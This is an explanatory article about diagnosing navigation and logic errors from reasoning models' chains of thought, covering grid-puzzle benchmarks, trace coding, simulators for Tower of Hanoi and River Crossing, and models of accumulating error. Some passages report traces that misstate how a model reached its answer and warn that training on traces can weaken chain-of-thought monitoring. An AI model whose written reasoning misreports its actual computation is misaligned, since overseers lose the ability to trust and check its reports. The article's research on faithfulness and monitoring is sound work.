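# Diagnosing navigation and logic errors from the chain of thought of reasoning models

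## What is a reasoning trace, and what does it mean to diagnose an error from one?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a problem and giving its answer. OpenAI says its models' traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a trace, a model may restate the problem, try an approach, drop it and try another. Researchers read traces to find where an attempt went wrong, such as a move through a maze wall or a line of a deduction that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Diagnosing an error from a trace means pointing to such a step and, usually, offering it as the explanation for a failure.

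It is common for research to treat the trace as an account of the model's internal computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, sorted 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from April 2024 to June 2025 by how much each relied on the trace. In 18.6% of them, the method depended on treating the trace this way. They give diagnosing errors by reading the trace as an example. The figure is approximate because a language model, GPT-4o, sorted the papers from excerpts.

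### How models come to write traces

A language model writes text one token at a time, computing each token from the problem and everything it has written so far. An ordinary model will write out intermediate steps if a user asks for them. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained further to write long intermediate text before it answers. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

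Training normally rewards a reasoning model only for a correct answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The model receives a question, writes intermediate tokens and gives its answer in a marked place. A program checks that answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make sequences with correct answers more likely, "with no guarantees of trace correctness". A trace full of false steps therefore receives the same reward as one without errors, provided that both end in a correct answer.

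Some developers, however, train the trace itself, for instance by rewarding short traces or valid steps. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this could make the text a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. The Chinese company DeepSeek added data and filtering to the training of its R1 model partly to stop its traces from mixing English and Chinese. If a trace from such a model reads smoothly, that is partly a result of this training.

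Kambhampati and colleagues prefer the term "derivational trace" because, they argue, "reasoning trace" suggests the steps of a human thinker. One of their examples is the "aha" that appears in some of R1's output. A person who says "aha" may be reporting a sudden change of mind, but when the model outputs it, the only difference in its next computation is that it has one more token to read. "Reasoning trace" is harmless if it refers only to the text and leaves open whether that text records any reasoning.

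The text can still affect what comes after it. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, and information moves only up the stack while the model computes a single token. A result that forms near the top can get back to the lower layers only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They defined "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest computation a network can do without writing an interpretable intermediate step, and calculated upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

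That argument covers only long computations. According to the theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a transformer can do some tasks just as well without its chain of thought, but on inherently serial tasks no training method can compress the chain into a few tokens. A model may therefore write out steps it does not need on an easy problem. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted a plausible but wrong final value in models' traces, and the models often copied it into their answers, though larger models depended less on the text. The larger models may have been able to do more of the reasoning internally, or they may have memorized the answers. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

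### A wrong step and a right answer

A small maze shows what a diagnosis can and cannot establish. The maze is a 3×3 grid with (0,0) as its top left cell. The first coordinate, x, increases to the right, and the second, y, increases downward. There is a wall at (1,1), and the task is to get from (0,0) to (2,2) by moving up, down, left or right through open cells.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
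| **y = 0** | start | open | open |
| **y = 1** | open | wall | open |
| **y = 2** | open | open | goal |

Suppose that a model's trace goes right to (1,0), down to (1,1), right to (2,1) and down to (2,2), and ends by stating that the goal has been reached. The final answer below it is (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2). This route is legal, even though the one in the trace runs through the wall.

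To study such a trace, a researcher divides it into steps. A step may be a sentence, a paragraph or, as here, a single move. The first error is the earliest step that is false or that the problem and the preceding steps do not justify. In this trace, it is the move from (1,0) to (1,1). The next move is also faulty because it starts from a cell that cannot be occupied, but that fault results from the first error, so diagnoses look for the first error rather than simply counting all of them. A trace is valid only if every step is correct under the rules of the task, so this one is invalid, even though it would have earned full reward in training.

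Someone who reads this trace might make any of three claims:

- The text contains an error.
- That error caused a wrong answer.
- The text is a true report of what the model computed.

It is easy to slide from one to the next, but they need different evidence.

A researcher can show that a trace contains an error using only its text and the rules of the task, without knowing anything about the inside of the model that wrote it. For a maze, a simulator can carry out the moves a model proposes and report the first illegal one. In this example, it would stop at the move to (1,1). If the steps are written in ordinary prose, they have to be checked by a person or by a model judge, which is a language model that grades or classifies the steps of a trace. Any mistakes the judge makes then affect the result.

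The claim that the error caused a wrong answer is false in this example, because the answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe the same pattern outside invented mazes, in arithmetic cases that other researchers documented. A model calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 when it adds up the perimeter, and never mentions the correction. Following the written steps literally would give a different answer from the model's.

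Even when the answer is wrong, an error in the trace may not be the cause. Suppose that the trace stays the same but the model answers (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,2). This path never enters the wall. It fails because it jumps from (2,0) to (2,2), skipping the cell between them. The trace's earlier move into the wall may have contributed to the jump or had no effect, and reading the text more closely will not show which.

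A comparison can. The researcher keeps the trace up to (1,0) and prepares two versions, one that goes on into the wall and one that makes the legal move to (2,0). From the end of each version the model then writes many rollouts, fresh continuations sampled from a chosen point in a trace. The difference in how often they fail measures the importance of the step, that is, how much it changes the probability of a given outcome:

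importance = P(wrong answer | move into the wall) − P(wrong answer | legal move)

In a hypothetical example, if 60 of 100 rollouts fail after the move into the wall and 20 of 100 fail after the legal move, the importance is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If both versions fail equally often, the error is real but did no measurable harm. Barez and colleagues point out a weakness in this method. An edited trace may be text that the model would hardly ever write, and the model may then behave oddly because the text is unusual, regardless of what the edited step says.

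A trace is faithful if it accurately reports what the model computed. In the original example, the trace is incomplete, because nothing in it leads from the route through the wall to the legal route given in the answer. The same text could have been produced in several ways. The model may have had the legal route from the start and written a trace that it did not use. It may have begun with the illegal route and repaired it while writing the answer. It may also have found a legal route by luck, since two of the six four-move routes from corner to corner avoid the wall.

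Barez and colleagues give four conditions for faithfulness. The steps must be causally relevant, so that changing a step can change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on something else, such as a hint in the prompt that the trace never mentions. The account must be complete, leaving out no critical cause. And the reasoning should be sound by the ordinary standards of logic or of the field. If only sound traces could be faithful, no faithful trace would ever reveal a mistake, but they add that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. The move into the wall is therefore evidence against faithfulness only because it conflicts with the legal answer.

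Evidence on faithfulness has to come from outside the trace. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes behavioral interpretability, which works from a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines its internal mechanisms. Researchers test faithfulness in both ways. They plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it, or they intervene on activity inside the network. Comparing rollouts is a behavioral test that can show that a step influenced the answer, but the trace may still leave out other causes.

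### Which traces outsiders can read

How much of this an outsider can do depends on the developer. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and see every token. They can also stop it in the middle of a trace, change a step and let it continue, or record what happens inside the network. They can then test all three claims. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host these models should return the raw text, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer it for the time being. DeepSeek is unusual among companies that sell access to a hosted model. Its *Thinking Mode* explains that its V4 models return the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer.

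Most companies that sell reasoning models don't return the full reasoning. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can ask for a summary, but they can't read the reasoning that their programs pass from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." These models return an empty field by default. Developers who opt in get a summary written by a different model, and a request for the model to set out its internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. Google returns only summaries for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, although it charges for the full text. According to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, last updated on November 23, 2026, Grok 4.7 returns a readable summary, and the full reasoning is available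 only in encrypted form.

Full reasoning traces were once easier to get. According to the Amazon Web Services guide *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but customers who wanted the same from the Claude 4 models had to contact their account team.

Summaries are unreliable for finding the first error in a trace. A summary of the maze trace might mention only a route along the top and down the right side, omitting the move into the wall. The summarizing model could also introduce an error of its own. Google nevertheless advises developers to study the summaries when a response is not what they expected. Doing so may help them reword a prompt, but it cannot establish which step went wrong first. Outsiders also cannot run rollouts from the middle of an encrypted trace, because they cannot cut it at a chosen step.

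Outsiders therefore diagnose the models they can read, which are often not the strongest. *SPaRC* (Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on puzzles that require drawing a path through a grid. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, solving 15.8% of the puzzles. The researchers could check the paths in its answers, more than half of which were invalid, but not the steps that led to them. The traces they read by hand came instead from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which had solved 4.0%, because its reasoning tokens were open. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model settles on an answer with when its trace states one, and found that the two often differed. Detecting when a model settles on an answer requires access to the network's internal activity, so the study used nine open-weight models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Only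 the developers of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, or people to whom they grant access, can check whether the same holds for those models.

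## What errors do people find when they read traces from grid puzzles?

The maze in the previous section had only one obstacle, a wall. Kaesberg and colleagues built SPaRC from harder puzzles, in which a route must also satisfy rules set by symbols printed on the board. To look for the causes of failure, they used a program to sort the models' final paths by type of fault, and they read 48 reasoning traces themselves.

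### The puzzles

SPaRC has 1,000 puzzles modeled on the video game *The Witness*, half for training and half for testing. Boards are two to six cells on each side. The solver draws a line from a start point to an end point along the edges of the cells, without visiting any point twice. The line can divide the board into regions, and several rules depend on which symbols share a region.

| Symbol | Rule |
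|---|---|
| Gap | The line cannot cross it. |
| Dot | The line must pass through it. |
| Stone | All the stones in one region must have the same color. |
| Star | Each star must share its region with exactly one other symbol of its color. |
| Triangle | The line must touch as many edges of the cell as the cell has triangles. |
| Polyomino | The region must have exactly the shape shown, or combine the shapes if there are several. |
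| Ylop | Its shape is subtracted from what the polyominoes in its region require. |

Coordinates increase in the same directions as in the maze, but they number edges as well as cells, so they go from 0 to 4 in each direction on a board of 2×2 cells. Symbols such as stars sit in rule cells, where both coordinates are odd. The line can pass only through positions where at least one coordinate is even.

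The board below matches the description in one of the published traces. A plus sign marks a position that the line can use.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 0** | + | start | + | + | + |
| **y = 1** | + | blue star | + | red star | + |
| **y = 2** | + | + | + | + | + |
| **y = 3** | + | red star | + | blue star | + |
| **y = 4** | + | end | + | + | + |

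All four stars can stay in one region, because each star then has exactly one partner of its own color. The rule doesn't require the line to separate the blue pair from the red pair, though trying to do so is tempting. The line only has to avoid dividing the board, so it can follow the left border through (1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3), (0,4), and (1,4).

### What people and models scored

Six people tried a random sample of 100 test puzzles. Three of them attempted each puzzle, and in 98 cases at least two solved it. The best model, o4-mini, solved 79 of the 500 test puzzles, or 15.8%. It solved 47.7% of puzzles at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 1.1% at the hardest, where people solved 94.5%.

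The comparison somewhat favors the people, because all six were students or researchers in computer science and data science, they could make more than one attempt, and a majority vote hides individual failures. But when Kaesberg and colleagues gave o4-mini eight attempts at each puzzle and counted any success, it still solved only 35.0% of them.

These model scores are from 2025, and newer models do better. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen 3.5 397B scored 38.0% on the text version of the same test puzzles and 48.4% when given pictures of the boards with the coordinates and symbols written in as text. They tested only open-weight models, so the results do not show how the strongest closed models would do.

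### Sorting the final paths by program

The program first checked whether each path was a legal line, ignoring the symbols. It tested for four faults, shown here for o4-mini and R1 70B, the version of DeepSeek R1 whose traces the researchers read.

| Fault in the final path | o4-mini | R1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect start or end | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Disconnected line, with a jump between points that are not neighbors | 27.6% | 52.4% |
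| Intersecting line, which crosses or overlaps itself | 31.2% | 35.8% |
| Rule-cell crossing, where the line leaves the edges and enters a cell | 51.2% | 57.6% |
| At least one of these faults | 59.2% | 82.2% |

One path can have several faults, so the first four rows add up to more than the last. Paths that were legal but broke a symbol's rule made up 25.0% of o4-mini's attempts and 13.8% of R1's, which is what remains after subtracting the illegal paths and the solved puzzles. Illegal paths therefore made up about 70% of o4-mini's failures and 86% of R1's.

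Crossing a rule cell was the most common error for both models, and again in the 2026 study of visual prompting by Kaesberg and colleagues. Across the seven models in that study, an average of only 52.9% of paths on the text puzzles stayed off the rule cells, and 46.7% were fully legal.

A program gives the same path the same label every time, but the label does not explain why the model made the error. A model may write a disconnected line because it mistakes two distant points for neighbors, or because it lists only the corners of an otherwise correct route. Some of these errors may have little to do with navigation. A prompt that stressed the path rules reduced them, and in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute over half of the failures in the single-answer format to formatting errors.

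### Reading 48 traces by hand

Kaesberg and colleagues examined the traces of R1 70B, a smaller model trained to imitate the original R1, to find out why models failed. They used puzzles with only one type of rule and kept the 48 attempts in which the path was legal but broke that rule.

Readers found logical fallacies in 36 of the 48 traces, misreadings of the grid or its coordinates in 26, and careless shortcuts over several steps in 23. They also counted 25 traces in which the model recognized a mistake or a dead end before it finished, which is not an error. The four counts add up to 110, so the categories overlap. At least 14 traces had both a fallacy and a misreading, since those two counts add up to 62.

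The star puzzle above shows how several of these can occur together. R1's trace describes a line from (1,0) to (1,4) as running down the middle of the board. In fact x = 1 runs through the left column of cells, and a line straight down would hit the star at (1,1). The model then looks for a way to loop around the blue stars and tries this route:

(1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (1,4)

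The route is legal, but it cuts off the bottom left cell and leaves the red star there without a partner. The model instead rejects the route because it "doesn't enclose the blue stars". But the blue stars already satisfy the rule because they are in the same region. The model writes that it is stuck and, according to Kaesberg and colleagues, submits its latest attempt. They attribute the failure to the model not recognizing that all four stars could share one region. A reader could equally well start the diagnosis at the misplaced middle line, or at the assumption that a pair of stars needs a loop around it.

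In a trace from a dot puzzle, R1 first hesitates over the size of the grid, then plans a route through four positions that it takes to be dots: (1,2), (2,4), (4,4) and (4,0). It describes the stretch from (4,4) to (4,0) as going down, although y is decreasing and the line is going up. In a final check, it marks each position as visited and concludes that the path is correct. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the model had mixed up x and y, so it drew the right path with its coordinates swapped. The check could not reveal this error because it relied on the same swapped coordinates.

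They also cite this trace as an example of a pattern in dot puzzles, in which the model notices that it missed a dot but doesn't correct its path. The published excerpts don't fit that description well, because they end with the model concluding that it has visited every dot. The caption's explanation, that the model misread the grid, fits much better.

The easiest error to diagnose is in R1's trace for a stone puzzle. The line starts at (4,0), which R1 labels the bottom right corner, but y increases downward, so it is the top right. R1 then infers that the line must go up and left to reach (0,0), which is directly to the left. Later it describes the cells (1,1) and (3,1) as a region on the left and (1,3) and (3,3) as a region on the right, but these are the top and bottom rows. The trace ends with the claim that each region has stones of only one color. A reader can confirm the corner error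 from the coordinate system in the prompt, without any theory of how the model works.

### What the hand counts can support

Every path in the sample of 48 traces was legal, so the sample excludes R1's most common failure, an illegal path. On the main test set, legal paths that broke a rule made up only about 14% of R1's failures. The counts therefore can't explain why models so often draw lines through rule cells.

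The sampled puzzles were also simpler than those in the main test set, with one type of rule each instead of an average of about 3.5. A model that has to satisfy dots, stones and triangles at once may make errors that single-rule puzzles would not reveal, such as forgetting one rule while working on another. All the traces came from one open model, the weakest of the four reasoning models tested. Kaesberg and colleagues warn that a model's intermediate reasoning can differ from its final answer, which may limit how far findings from traces generalize.

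They also did not report a similar reading of successful traces. R1 may misread coordinates and take shortcuts just as often when it solves a puzzle, but correct the mistake later or reach the right answer despite it. If so, these errors would be common in its traces but would not distinguish failed attempts from successful ones.

The sample is also small. Even if it were drawn at random from all failures of this kind, 36 out of 48 would be compatible with a true rate between about 61% and 85%. The counts for misread grids and careless shortcuts, 26 and 23, are too close to show which is more common.

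It is also unclear whether another reader would have assigned the same labels. Kaesberg and colleagues do not say how many people coded the 48 traces or report any measure of agreement. The panels of three people were for solving puzzles, not for coding traces. The paper also names its categories without defining them. "Logical fallacy" is especially broad, and a reader could apply it to almost any wrong conclusion, including one that follows from a misread grid.

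Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find a logical fallacy in 75% of traces, the same share as in SPaRC. If they assigned the label at random, they would still agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of traces. If they actually agreed on 80%, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. So 80% agreement can be much less impressive than it sounds when one label is very common.

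In studies of other kinds of trace, agreement between coders depends heavily on what they have to decide. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which covers physics and mathematics, pairs of coders agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the first error only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if labels one step apart counted as a match. The pilot also asked for the type of error, but two of the categories accounted for 74.5% of the judgments, and the main study dropped the question. This is a reason to treat SPaRC's counts with caution, since they are counts of error types.

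Coders can agree more often when they have clear definitions or a fixed procedure. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), two people independently labeled the role of each step in a trace, such as planning or reasoning, using the same division into steps. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was above 0.8, though the labelers were not looking for errors. *CodeTracer* (2026) is closer to diagnosis. For AI agents that write and run code, it starts from a failed test and works backward to the decision that led to it. A second person independently labeled a random 15% of the runs, and kappa for the critical step was 0.73. A failed test gives every coder the same place to start, and a wrong path through a SPaRC puzzle could do the same.

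A written protocol might also separate SPaRC's overlapping categories. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people coded models' reasoning on familiar puzzles by dividing each step into a premise and a conclusion. A wrong conclusion counts as a deductive failure if its premise is correct and as a compounded failure if its premise is also wrong. R1's decision to move up and left in the stone puzzle would be a compounded failure, because it rests on the false premise about the corner. SPaRC's categories let a reader call the same step a misread grid, a logical fallacy or both.

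Reading by hand is also slow, so newer studies give much of the work to a model. *TuringSpace* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 293 failed attempts at interactive spatial puzzles. The reasoning in these attempts had a median length of about 11,600 tokens and a maximum of about 202,000. An author checked 50 of the attempts and agreed with 92% of the labels. That is encouraging, but checking a proposed label is easier than choosing one independently, and seeing the proposal may make the reader more inclined to agree.

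### Search terms in maze traces

Another way to cover many traces is to search them for particular words. Van Noesel (2026) did this with maze-solving traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The mazes had exactly one route between any two cells. Van Noesel presented them in 11 formats, including pictures, drawings made of text characters, and adjacency lists, which give each cell's open neighbors. Each attempt's score was the percentage of the correct route that the model completed before its first error.

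The keyword search left out the smallest mazes, which left about 3,300 traces. Unlike SPaRC's hand-read sample, these included successes. A program recorded which of nine categories of words appeared in each trace. Words such as "queue", "visited" and "parent" counted as evidence of a formal search algorithm, a systematic method for exploring a maze. "Right-hand" and "southeast" indicated a rule of thumb, such as following one wall or heading toward the goal. "I made it" and "easy, right?" counted as declarations of confidence. Van Noesel excluded the name "breadth-first search" because the model often mentioned that algorithm without using it.

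Gemini tended to score higher when its traces contained words associated with algorithms, and lower when they contained rules of thumb or declarations of confidence. This suggests that it does better when it searches systematically and worse when its traces contain unfounded claims of success.

The evidence is weaker than that because the correlations appear to be between averages for each maze format, not between individual traces, and the format can affect both the words in a trace and the score. An adjacency list is already in the form a search algorithm needs, which makes the algorithm easy to write out and the maze easy to solve. With pictures, Gemini got even the starting cell wrong in 78% of cases on the larger mazes when it answered in coordinates, so no search strategy could have made those attempts succeed.

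Averages across puzzle formats can be misleading. Suppose that 80% of traces for adjacency lists mention an algorithm, compared with 10% for pictures, and that every adjacency-list attempt scores 95% and every picture attempt scores 20%, whether or not the trace mentions an algorithm. Traces that mention an algorithm would then have a much higher average score across the two formats, even though mentioning one makes no difference within either format.

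The word lists also have problems. Van Noesel describes the declarations of confidence as unfounded, but the list includes "correct", "complete" and "solved", and searching for these words doesn't show whether the confidence was justified. The lists came from only 10 traces in a single format and were checked on one trace from each of the 11 formats. Three of the nine categories correlated significantly with the score. With nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant correlation even if none of the categories were related to the score.

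The search also probably did not cover the model's full reasoning. Google returns only summaries for this model, so the texts that Van Noesel calls internal reasoning traces may be summaries that left out an algorithm or sounded more confident than the original.

Comparing traces of the same maze in the same format would remove the largest of these problems. Even then, a model might fall back on rules of thumb because a systematic search had already failed, in which case the rules of thumb would not be the cause of the difficulty. To test the strategy's effect, a researcher would have to change the strategy, for example by instructing the model to use a particular algorithm on a random half of the attempts.

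## How can a program find the first wrong move?

In a puzzle with exact rules, a simulator can carry out a model's moves in order and check whether each one is legal. A keyword search can cover thousands of traces, but it cannot make this check. The program that sorted the failures in SPaRC checked only final paths, but researchers can also simulate the solutions that a model tries out inside its trace.

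### From a trace to an illegal move

Tower of Hanoi is a common test. Disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. Suppose that a model has to move three disks, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 3, and its solution begins like this:

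| Proposed move | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty | |
| Disk 1 to peg 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 | legal |
| Disk 2 to peg 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | legal |
| Disk 3 to peg 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | illegal: disk 3 would rest on disk 1 |

The simulator reports move 3 as the first illegal move and names the broken rule.

A trace may contain many such lists, mixed with ordinary prose. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, used the following procedure to check them:

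1. A program searches the trace for candidate solutions, such as lists that follow "moves =". The prompt had told the models to write out a complete list whenever they explored a solution.
2. The program removes comments, puts the moves into a standard format and discards repeated lists, keeping only the first copy.
3. It records where each candidate appeared, as a fraction of the trace's length.
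4. A simulator runs the moves. For Tower of Hanoi, it checks that both pegs exist, that the source peg has a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that it will not land on a smaller one.
5. The simulator records the first illegal move and the type of fault. If every move is legal, it compares the final position with the goal.

Under this procedure, a list that the model abandons halfway counts as incorrect even if all its moves are legal, because it does not reach the goal.

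### What the simulators found

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to the third peg. | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forward. | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. | 11 for three pairs |
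| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones. | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

The Tower of Hanoi formula follows from the rules. To free the largest disk, the solver must move all the smaller ones out of the way and then put them back on top, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 2³ − 1 = 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

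The study used 25 responses from each model at each size. For the analysis of traces, it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which returned its full thinking. In Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues found that with one to four disks, correct solutions tended to come early, and candidates became less accurate as the trace went on. With five to seven disks, later candidates were somewhat more accurate. From eight disks upward, almost none were correct at any point. (Near the sizes where models began to fail, their traces also became shorter.)

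Shojaee and colleagues call the pattern on small puzzles "overthinking", because the model continues after finding the answer. One of their published traces suggests another possible cause. Claude solves a two-disk puzzle in three moves and then goes over the solution six more times. The goal description, as Claude quotes it, leaves out disk 2, and the trace repeatedly returns to the question of whether this is a typo. The simulator's data would show only one correct candidate, because the program discards the copies.

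Their trace for a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs shows a more serious gap. Claude sends actor 1 and agent 1 across and brings agent 1 back. It then rejects the position because it wrongly concludes that actor 2 is with agent 1 without agent 2. Agent 2 is on the same bank, so the position is legal. Later, Claude makes the same two moves, accepts them, and sends actor 2 and agent 2 across. The new position is illegal because actor 1 is with agent 2 while agent 1 is on the other bank, but Claude calls the result "Perfect!" and submits it.

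A simulator would mark the third move of this answer as the first illegal one. It would miss the earlier error, where the model wrongly rejected a legal position, because that error is not a move. The first illegal move can therefore come well after the first error in the trace. But simulators avoid some mistakes that people make. For example, the note that Shojaee and colleagues added to the trace identifies the right move but puts the violation on the wrong bank.

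In the final answers, the first illegal move usually came long before the end. In Tower of Hanoi, it came around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. In River Crossing with three pairs, it came as early as move 4 of 11. Models sometimes failed earlier on 12 disks than on ten. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference in Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble carrying out exact steps as well as finding a strategy.

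### Was the fault in the models or in the test?

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Some of its objections are still worth taking seriously, and one is plainly right.

The objection is that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat for three people cannot get six or more pairs across without breaking the rules, but Apple's original tests included such puzzles and counted every response to them as a failure. In general, a puzzle with n pairs and a boat for k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1.

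Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing the puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that their conclusion still held because the models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, a solvable problem that takes only 11 moves. This is a good defense of the result for the models they tested, but it doesn't show that reasoning models in general fail at three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of a range of solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model had little trouble with two-person boats, which can get at most three pairs across the river. It also reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

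The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which keeps every actor with their own agent. This takes 197 moves (99 trips over and 98 back), but the solver only has to repeat one pattern. There is no such simple routine for five pairs and a boat that holds three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty, which is also why Shojaee and colleagues caution against comparing sizes across puzzles.

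#### Output limits

Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions might not fit into a model's output. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit in Apple's study. Models may also stop before reaching the limit. Lawsen cites one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they did very well, although he ran only a few trials.

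This objection cannot explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed the tests with more than 12 disks and pointed out that models began to fail at seven or eight, far below the limit, which is consistent with Lawsen's own calculation. An answer that runs out of space should also consist of legal moves that stop short of the goal, but in the simulator the models made illegal moves early on. Shojaee and colleagues reply that writing the short program tests a different ability from carrying out the steps.

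Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether response length explained the failures. They asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous moves had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight disks, so the length of a single response was not the only problem. But solving eight disks takes 255 correct moves, and splitting them into short requests does not remove the risk that one will be wrong.

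#### Small errors over many steps

A model can be very reliable at each step and still fail a long puzzle. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting T tokens right in a row is p^T. Lawsen gives the example of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a ten-disk solution:

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

With p = 0.999, the chance falls below 0.005%. Lawsen adds that this assumes a model cannot recognize its limits and adapt.

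The formula also shows why a sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has lost the method. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and still found sharp drops beyond a certain size. They argue that a model using a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, while one matching patterns should fail abruptly. But in the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so a model with a constant 99% chance of making each move correctly would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles and 8% of eight-disk puzzles.

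In reply to the related claim that random sampling causes the failures, Shojaee and colleagues set R1's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At that setting, R1 failed at eight disks, though it had solved 18.2% of those puzzles with normal sampling. Random choice was therefore not the main cause. Errors could still have accumulated, because a model can compute the wrong token even at temperature zero.

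The positions of the first illegal moves are better evidence against a single, constant error rate. A first error around move 100 in Tower of Hanoi suggests a rate of about 1% per move, while one around move 4 in River Crossing suggests about 25%. Even within Tower of Hanoi, a 1% rate would give 73% accuracy on five disks, where Claude was nearly perfect.

Other studies find that the error rate changes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models became less accurate per step as tasks got longer, and made more mistakes when the text they were reading included their earlier mistakes. Writing out reasoning reduced the second effect. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) report in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that the formula for independent errors fits their data poorly. They propose that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each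 earlier token, and that a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold.

Their formula has two parameters: r, a rate of noise, and q, the number of ways in which an output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to this, where c is the length of the task:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table below compares this with independent errors, using made-up rates that give the same accuracy at 100 steps.

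| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors (r = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 300 | 25% | 11% |

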